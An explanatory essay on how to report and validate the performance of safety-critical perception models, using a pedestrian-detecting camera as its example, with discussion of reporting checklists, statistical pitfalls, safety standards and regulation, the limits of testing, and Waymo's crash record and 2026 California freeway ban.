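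Most of these entries appear in existing guidelines, though none is a complete template for the camera. Besides model cards, there is *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a 32-item checklist for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. The others come from medicine. *Metrics reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) covers how to choose metrics for image analysis. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers studies of how accurately AI diagnoses a condition.

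The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist comes closest to requiring class-wise results. It calls for a confusion matrix, which cross-tabulates the AI's results against the true diagnoses. TRIPOD+AI has no such item, although it requires the number of outcome events in each analysis. REFORMS requires the number of cases in each class and, if one individual can fill several rows of the data, the number of individuals. Researchers choose the metrics and must justify their choice, so a paper could satisfy REFORMS without giving recall for any class.

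Maier-Hein and colleagues warn that a metric covering all classes at once can hide poor performance on one of them. To prevent this, they always recommend a measure for each class that covers all thresholds, such as the area under the ROC curve, but they make measures at the chosen threshold, such as recall, optional. A team could follow this advice, publish an excellent ROC area for detecting people, and never reveal that the camera misses 40% of them at the threshold it uses. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* avoids this problem by recommending that developers list all four error rates from the confusion matrix and explain which ones they prioritized.

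Requirements for intervals also differ. TRIPOD+AI calls for confidence intervals on all performance estimates, including those for important subgroups. STARD-AI calls for the precision of each accuracy estimate, and REFORMS for uncertainty estimates and an explanation of how the researchers calculated them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* recommends giving results for each group, instrument and environment, and for combinations of these, but with intervals only "when possible". Maier-Hein and colleagues don't include intervals in their four steps for selecting classification metrics.

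REFORMS includes questions about which samples the researchers left out and why, how they handled corrupt ones, and where they would not expect their findings to hold. STARD-AI includes questions about indeterminate results and whether the condition is as common in the data as in the intended population. None of the three checklists includes precision at the expected field prevalence, which would be the most useful figure for anyone who has to respond to the alarms.

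Following a checklist doesn't make a model good. Collins and colleagues state that theirs is not a tool for judging quality. Authors can also leave gaps in a checklist. Researchers who filled in the STARD-AI checklist for one study of sound recordings left the lines for sample size and for error analysis and bias blank.

### How often do papers comply?

Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 15.4% had a section on evaluation, and 17.4% had one on limitations. Among the 100 most downloaded models, the shares were 47% and 39%. Developers who gave results tended to give overall results for the test set.

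*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 cards from the same platform. Many of those cards mentioned limitations and bias, but few discussed them in depth. The difference from 15.4% is too large to attribute to three years of progress alone, and the two studies also chose their cards differently and used different criteria.

Confidence intervals are rare in medical imaging research. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) checked 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to include intervals in applications for AI-enabled medical devices, as André and colleagues note.

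Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored studies of 71 models that predict how COVID-19 patients will fare. The machine learning studies reported 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items, and studies with conventional statistical models reported 38.1% of the items in the older TRIPOD checklist. These percentages are hard to interpret, because the checklists differ and most of the studies appeared years before TRIPOD+AI. The choice of metrics is more informative. For tests on outside data, the ROC area was missing for only 4 of the 71 models, but recall was missing for 39. The gap in the advice on metrics therefore also appears in what many researchers report.

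Other reviews give different scores. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reports average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60% across 28 studies of cancer care. Only 7 of the 28 (25%) met the item on class imbalance, but this figure may understate adherence because the item applies only to studies that tried to correct imbalance. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes a check of abstracts from two 18-month periods. Fewer than one in five reported performance with a confidence interval, and the share did not rise between the two periods.

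### Ranking models with one number

Competition organisers and buyers often need to rank models, and a page of tables doesn't do that. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many companies have already decided to deploy a model and only need to know which available one is best. A single number is fine for that purpose, as long as someone chooses it beforehand and gives its formula.

The ranking of methods is often less certain than it looks. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) studied claims in MICCAI 2023 papers that a new method beats the previous best. More than 80% of the papers made such a claim, but only 13% of those on classification tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The median difference in accuracy was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images.

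On 500 images, a 0.01 difference in accuracy is five images. Suppose two models disagree on 45 images, and the new model is right on 25 of these and the old one on 20. Without other evidence, there is about a 23% chance that the new model is not really better. Christodoulou and colleagues calculated this probability for each paper and found that it was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and above 30% for 58%. They had to estimate how often the models agreed from other datasets, but the conclusion held when they varied the estimate. Supporting a difference of 0.01 would take at least about 4,000 test images.

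A doubtful ranking can still affect which systems get attention. Opitz looked up citations for the eight top-ranked systems in the 2017 tweet sentiment competition. The two joint winners had 555 and 271, and none of the others had more than 30. The fifth-placed system had 23, although its accuracy was the highest and its recall varied less between classes than either winner's. Few readers seem to have looked beyond the winners, though citations are a coarse measure and the winners may have had better ideas.

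Opitz suggests naming several winners when there is no strong case for one metric. For a safety task, organisers could instead set a minimum and rank only the models that meet it. For example, they could pick the model with the lowest expected cost among those that find at least 90% of people both by day and at night. If there are too many classes to list, Opitz proposes reporting how much scores vary between them. Naming the worst few classes would also help.

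### Chance findings among many slices

Each extra slice is another chance for an unlucky result. Suppose the camera truly finds 60% of people in every one of 20 slices, and each slice has 20 independent images. The chance that it finds 8 or fewer in a given slice, a recall of 0.40 or less, is 5.65%. The chance that this happens in at least one slice is

1 − (1 − 0.0565)²⁰ = 0.69

So the worst slice will usually look alarming even though no slice is worse than any other.

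*Model Cards for Model Reporting* recommends reporting results for combinations of factors. In its example, when a smile detector classified a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Such results are harder to report because each combination has fewer images. Two kinds of light, three kinds of weather, three distances and four postures make 72 combinations, so the camera's 100 images of people would average fewer than two per combination.

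Developers can limit the problem by naming a few slices before the test, based on what they expect to be dangerous. They can also split the 5% risk of a false finding equally among the 20 slices, like the error allowance for the six intervals earlier. Without this Bonferroni correction, a slice counts as worse than 0.60 if the camera finds 7 or fewer of the 20 people. With it, the limit is 5:

| | No correction | Bonferroni |
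|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false finding in 20 equal slices | 35% | 3% |
| Chance of noticing a slice with a true recall of 0.30 | 77% | 42% |

For a camera near pedestrians, missing a bad slice is a worse error than a false alarm. Developers looking for problems can therefore skip the correction if they check each apparently bad slice on new images. Partheniadis and colleagues also made no correction when they compared their two groups of studies item by item, reasoning that each item has its own meaning. Without a correction or new data, though, nobody should claim that the camera fails in a particular slice.

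The claim that recall is above 0.50 in *every* slice needs no correction if each slice passes its own test with a 5% risk of error. If recall in one slice is really below 0.50, the developers would make the claim only if that slice passed by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other slices there are. But with a true recall of 0.60, a slice needs roughly 150 independent people for an 80% chance of passing. Even then, 20 independent slices would all pass only about 1% of the time, so the developers would need far more people or a better camera.

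### Details chosen to flatter

With more figures to choose from, developers can also more easily quote only the flattering ones. The camera's developers could truthfully advertise a recall of 0.99 without adding that it is for clear paths, or a recall of 0.70 for people without adding that it is by day. They could also redraw the slices. If 20 of the "day" images were taken at dusk and the camera found the person in 14 of them, merging these with the night images would give a "low light" recall of 18/40, or 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the night images alone.

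Headline numbers have the same weakness, because someone picks them from the same set of figures and readers can't see the alternatives. The remedy is for developers to choose the layout, slices and threshold before the test, then fill in every line. Under STARD-AI, authors should state which thresholds, and which analyses of how accuracy varies, were planned and which were exploratory. If the developers also publish the counts for the smallest slices, a reviewer can separate slices that were merged to make the results look better. Even with these rules, readers can't tell whether the developers ran the test several times and reported only one run.

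### Phrases that overclaim

| Phrase | Accurate replacement |
|---|---|
| "98% accurate" | "Right on 98% of test images, 90% of which showed a clear path; found the person in 60 of 100 images" |
| "Tested on 10,000 images" | "Tested on 9,900 images without people and 100 images of ten people" |
| "80% of its alarms are real" | "80% of person alarms were right when 1% of images showed people; about 28% expected where 0.1% do" |
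| "False alarm rate of 0.15%" | "15 false alarms in 9,900 images without a person; at ten frames a second, about 54 false frames an hour" |
| "Works at night" | "Found the person in 4 of 20 night images, which showed two people" |
| "Proven in real-world conditions" | "Tested on summer drives in one city" |
| "Outperforms the previous version" | "Found the person in 10 more of the same 100 images, which show only ten people, so the difference may be chance" |
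| "TRIPOD+AI compliant" | "Reports the items on the TRIPOD+AI checklist, which does not judge the quality of the model" |

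## What evidence should be required before safety depends on a perception model?

Even an honest report doesn't settle whether the camera may control a machine's brakes. Someone has to decide beforehand which results would be good enough and which would stop the project. It makes sense to start with steps that endanger nobody, and to let the camera act around real people only after it has passed them. The table sets out one such sequence of gates:

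| Gate | What the developers must do | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions and hazards | List the roads, weather, speeds and people the machine will meet, and what could go wrong | The machine has no safe response when it leaves those conditions |
| Limits | Set a maximum rate of misses and false alarms for each class and slice | They chose the limits after seeing results, or set them only for the average |
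| New sites and periods | Test on data that another team collected at places and times absent from training | The confidence interval for any class or slice extends past its limit |
| Rare and hostile conditions | Stage fog, low sun, unusual clothing, dirty lenses and attempts to fool the camera | The camera repeatedly misses the same kind of person |
| Silent run | Run the camera at the real site without control of the brakes | It exceeds the false alarm limit, or meets many scenes unlike the tests |
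| Staged release | Start with a few slow machines and expand after a set number of encounters | The camera misses someone dangerously, or managers expand by the calendar |
| Monitoring | Audit encounters, and fix in advance the results that would withdraw the camera | Nobody has the authority to withdraw it, or a failure could go unnoticed for months |
| Changes | Repeat the affected tests after every new model, sensor or mounting | Approval of the new version depends on the old version's results |

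The camera in the rewritten report would not meet the requirement for limits, because its developers never set any. It would also not meet the requirement for testing at new sites and in new periods, because they tested it only on summer drives along familiar streets.

Ordinary drives include few people in fog and probably nobody trying to fool the camera, so the developers have to stage such cases. They can't use the results to estimate the miss rate on the road, because they chose the cases for their difficulty. But if the camera misses a man in a dark coat at dusk five times out of five, they have found a hazard that a thousand easy encounters might not have revealed.

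A withdrawal trigger also needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the camera may miss at most 1 person in 1,000, and the operators audit 1,000 encounters a month with a second sensor. If they withdraw the camera after four misses in a month, a camera exactly at the limit will set off the trigger in about 2% of months, and one with five times that miss rate will do so in about 74%.

Retesting after changes is probably the easiest requirement to skip. But field results from the old version can't simply be assumed to hold for the new one, as the 50 copies of one image classifier showed. Developers can limit the work by listing in advance which tests each kind of change requires. A new lens, for example, requires new field and staged tests but leaves most of the list of hazards unchanged.

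### From a tolerated collision rate to a number of people

Take the limit on missed people. Suppose the operators decide to tolerate one collision with a person per 100,000 hours of operation. (This figure and the ones below are invented.) Write H for that rate and D for the number of times per hour that the machine must brake for a person. Let m be the share of these encounters in which the camera fails to detect the person in time to stop. Let s be the share of such failures that end in a collision, because the person doesn't step aside and no other safeguard works. Then

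collision rate = D × m × s, so m must be at most H / (D × s)

At 10 frames per second, 36 frames an hour on the quiet road show a person. If each person stays in view for one second, that makes 3.6 encounters an hour. Suppose one in 36 requires braking, which is one every ten hours, and one failure in ten ends in a collision. The limit is then

m = 0.00001 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.001

The camera may miss at most 1 person in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes 2,995 encounters without a miss, by the earlier formula.

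These have to be encounters rather than images, because a camera with a recall of 0.60 per image could be well within this limit or exceed it by a factor of fifty, depending on how its misses are spread across encounters.

The encounters also have to involve different people. If 300 volunteers walk past ten times each, and the results of one person's walks have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 encounters provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. Even with no misses, they would show only that the camera misses fewer than about 1 person in 180. The developers would have to stage most of the encounters, because if a suitable one occurred on the road every ten hours, a single machine would need almost 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years without a break, to collect enough.

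A test that allows no misses also rejects many good cameras, so the developers may prefer a longer test that allows some. They would need roughly 19,450 encounters, with up to 12 misses allowed, to give a camera that misses 1 person in 2,000 about an 80% chance of passing.

The least reliable number in the calculation is probably s. If half of the failures, rather than a tenth, end in a collision, the limit tightens to 1 in 5,000 and the test needs about 15,000 encounters. The developers can't estimate s from the other safeguards' ordinary failure rates, because fog or darkness may cause the camera and its backup to fail together.

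An overall limit also fails to protect people in rare conditions. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in snow. A camera that missed 1 person in 10 in snow and nobody in other conditions would meet the overall limit exactly, but people walking in snow would face 100 times the permitted miss rate. Each slice therefore needs its own limit, and snow needs its own 2,995 test encounters. The developers may find it cheaper to exclude snow from the operating conditions, if the machine can detect snow and stop.

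False alarms are much easier to test, because almost every hour of operation offers chances for one. If the operators accept one needless hard stop every ten hours, 30 hours without one is enough.

### What standards and regulators require

The developers could not have taken their figure of 1 in 1,000 from any of the main standards. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to detect a person in a dark coat. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown. They must define acceptance criteria and validation targets, but they choose the values. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in road vehicles, including how developers specify and maintain their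 datasets and what they do after release.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many topics the argument must address and calls for independent assessment. It also requires indicators that would show, once the product is in use, that one of the argument's assumptions has failed. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the part of a safety case for a machine learning component. Its six stages cover the work from the system's hazards through to the deployed model, and it keeps the verification data away from the team that trains the model.

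The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges AI medical devices one at a time, so the required performance can differ between devices. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous detector of diabetic eye disease. The device's trial had preset minimums of 85% for recall and 82.5% for the share of patients without the disease who were correctly cleared. Final guidance from December 2024 describes how a company can get advance approval for planned changes to a model if it specifies the changes and the tests each must pass. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that companies provide results for subgroups and a plan for monitoring performance. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure such devices' performance in the real world.

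The most relevant parts of the EU's AI Act are three articles on "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 13 requires instructions that state the expected accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the known circumstances that could affect it. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life.

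| Document | What it requires of a perception model | Who sets the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Acceptance criteria and validation targets for hazardous scenarios | Developer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI, its data and its use after release | Developer |
| UL 4600 | A safety case, independent assessment and indicators in use | Developer, with an assessor checking the argument |
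| AMLAS | An argument that links the system's hazards to the model's tests | Developer |
| FDA review | Evidence of safety and effectiveness for the intended use | Developer and agency, device by device |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 15 and 72 | Appropriate and declared accuracy, then monitoring | Provider, with technical standards to follow |

Leaving the numerical limits open makes sense because a robot mower and a driverless taxi need different ones. But a developer can set a lenient limit, meet it and truthfully claim to have followed the standard. Reviewers should ask for the calculation behind the limit as well as the test result. Under the AI Act, a provider could also declare overall accuracy without giving recall for people, unless technical standards or regulators require more.

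Some rules do contain numbers. The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets maximum rates of dangerous failure for each safety level and recommends practices for reaching them. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that users of the standard still did not agree on what failure rate developers can claim for a system by following those practices.

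The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows these "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

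Even after 2028, these articles may not apply directly to the camera. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed more than the timetable. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that it also moved machinery to the part of Annex I that leaves AI to each sector's own law, where road vehicles already were. The developers of a camera for a forklift or a car would therefore find their requirements mainly in machinery or vehicle law.

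### Can testing prove a very low failure rate?

The camera's limit of 1 in 1,000 is within reach of a determined test programme. For the rarest and worst failures, the same arithmetic gives impossible amounts of testing:

| What the developers want to show | Evidence needed with no failures, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The camera misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 | 2,995 encounters |
| A car's injury rate is below 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
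| A car's death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The two rates for cars are those of US drivers in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. They also noted that safer cars are harder to assess because they produce fewer failures to count.

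Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

They also examined a popular shortcut in which developers fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line to predict when it will be low enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the developers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

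Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what one can conclude from a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no other information, they derived

chance of running a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without prior knowledge, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure. Prior knowledge can improve the odds, but someone who tests for only a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million more must have believed before testing that the system was almost that reliable.

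The formula can help plan a staged release. An operator who follows 1,000 failure-free hours with a stage of 100 hours has a 91% chance of completing that stage without a failure. With a stage of 10,000 hours, the chance is only 9%. The operator can limit the harm that can occur before a fault appears by growing the fleet in steps that are small relative to its failure-free hours.

Some engineers reject such probabilities for design faults, and others have taken the impossibility of proof as a reason to certify aircraft software without it. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both when they returned to the subject in 2011. They argued that if the evidence supports only limited confidence, the calculation should show that. Society could then decide openly whether to accept a less demanding target at first, instead of pretending that good engineering practice had proved that the software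 met a stricter one. They had also never set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the budget.

### Safety cases, simulation and field records

A safety case combines several kinds of evidence, so developers don't need to prove everything by testing. They might argue that the camera detects people in daylight, that a radar covers most of its misses, and that the machine slows down in fog. But such an argument is only as good as its assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining evidence supports stronger claims, but that these are often still several orders of magnitude too weak for the most critical systems.

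The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Independent assessors can reduce this problem if they have the time and data to look for failures themselves.

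Simulation makes it practical to test a perception model on billions of encounters. As Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but the doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are correct. For perception, the main doubt is whether simulated people are as hard to detect as real ones. If there is a 5% chance that simulated people are easier to detect in some way that hides dangerous misses, no number of simulated encounters can raise confidence in the camera above about 95%. Developers have to check the simulator against staged and real encounters, which are scarcest for the rare conditions they most want to simulate.

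The third alternative is to release the system carefully and build up its operating record through use. Bishop defends a version of this in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, arguing that software doesn't have to be almost perfect on its own if outside safeguards prevent most accidents and engineers correct faults once they appear. A fleet has an advantage here because one car's failure can lead to a correction in all of them.

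But the evidence arrives only after the public has taken the risk. A correction can also fail or introduce a worse fault. And a record applies only to the environment that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

### Waymo's record and California's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest published record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the distance driven.

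With about 182 injury crashes, the rate is precise to within about 15%, so chance can't explain the difference. The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is right for estimating the effect on today's roads, but an attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

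In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reports its own check of Waymo's crashes. Its researchers recoded the reported crashes by a common standard and counted 64 police-reportable ones in about 50 million driverless miles.

The record supports weaker conclusions about deaths alone. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance, that is a reduction of at least 85%. But at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely show an improvement.

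The 82% is also an average over different kinds of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones, which made up almost half of its total. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo's cars do there.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that similar incidents had occurred on May 18 and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.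 Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

Waymo then suspended freeway driving elsewhere too. It had offered freeway trips in five metropolitan areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The halt to freeway rides in California was Waymo's second there in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

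The good average and the ban are compatible, because an extremely dangerous condition can hardly affect the average if it is rare enough. Suppose one mile in 10,000 of Waymo's driving, or about 27,000 miles, passed through a construction closure. (The real share isn't public.) If its cars had caused injury crashes there at 100 times the human rate, they would have had about ten more. The total would rise from 182 to 192, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

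The absence of injuries in closures is also weak evidence, because with no injury crashes in 27,000 miles, the true rate could still be about 29 times the human rate. The department had better evidence than a crash rate, since cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working on foot. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that this continued despite corrective actions. Three cars entering the same closure are probably closer to one failure than to three, but a recurrence six months later suggests that the earlier fix was incomplete.

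These incidents don't show which part of the system failed. The cars may have missed the cones and signs, or recognised them and still planned a path through. The incidents also don't undermine the results on city streets, where Waymo continued to operate. California restricted operation in the conditions where the problem had appeared, which fits the evidence better than a complete ban or relying on the 82% figure.

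Waymo already uses many of the gates in the table. Paoletto describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads, and Waymo carried employees in new cities before opening rides to the public. In July 2026, it began driving a new vehicle model with a specialist on board. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) describes crash rates as one of several contributions to a safety case. The November incidents suggest that Waymo's own triggers were too loose for construction zones, since the regulator stopped freeway driving in California before Waymo stopped it elsewhere.

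### When the alternative is worse

Strict evidence requirements can also lead to deaths, because people keep using whatever the new system would have replaced. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* summarises a model by Kalra and David Groves that compared 500 scenarios. They found that introducing automated cars sooner and letting them improve faster could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time.

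Based on Waymo's figures, a suspension that moved a million miles of city driving back to human drivers would be expected to lead to about three more injury crashes. That figure comes from city streets, so it doesn't apply to the freeway ban. A ban limited to freeways preserves the benefit on city streets, where the evidence for it is good, which is another reason to withdraw a system condition by condition when possible.

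The case for early release also depends on how quickly someone would notice a mistake. Suppose existing machines injure 10 people a year at some site. New machines would probably injure 5, but there is a 20% chance that they have a hidden flaw and would injure 30. Another year of testing would settle which. Waiting that year adds an expected 0.8 × 5 = 4 injuries that the new machines would have prevented. Releasing them now adds an expected 0.2 × 20 = 4 injuries for each year that the flaw goes unnoticed.

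| Time until monitoring reveals the flaw | Expected cost of releasing now | Expected cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1 injury | 4 injuries |
| One year | 4 injuries | 4 injuries |
| Two years | 8 injuries | 4 injuries |

A developer who wants to skip a year of tests should have to show that monitoring would find a serious flaw within months and that the operators would then withdraw the machine. If the only monitoring is a count of collisions, early release is much harder to justify.

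Totals like these also don't show who gets hurt. Waymo's low crash rate benefits passengers and other road users in the city, but it does not reduce the risk to workers in a freeway closure. A regulator can reasonably accept a new system that is better on average and still limit the risk to each group it could injure. For the camera, that would mean comparing its miss rate with the existing alternative's, separately for people by day, at night and in snow.
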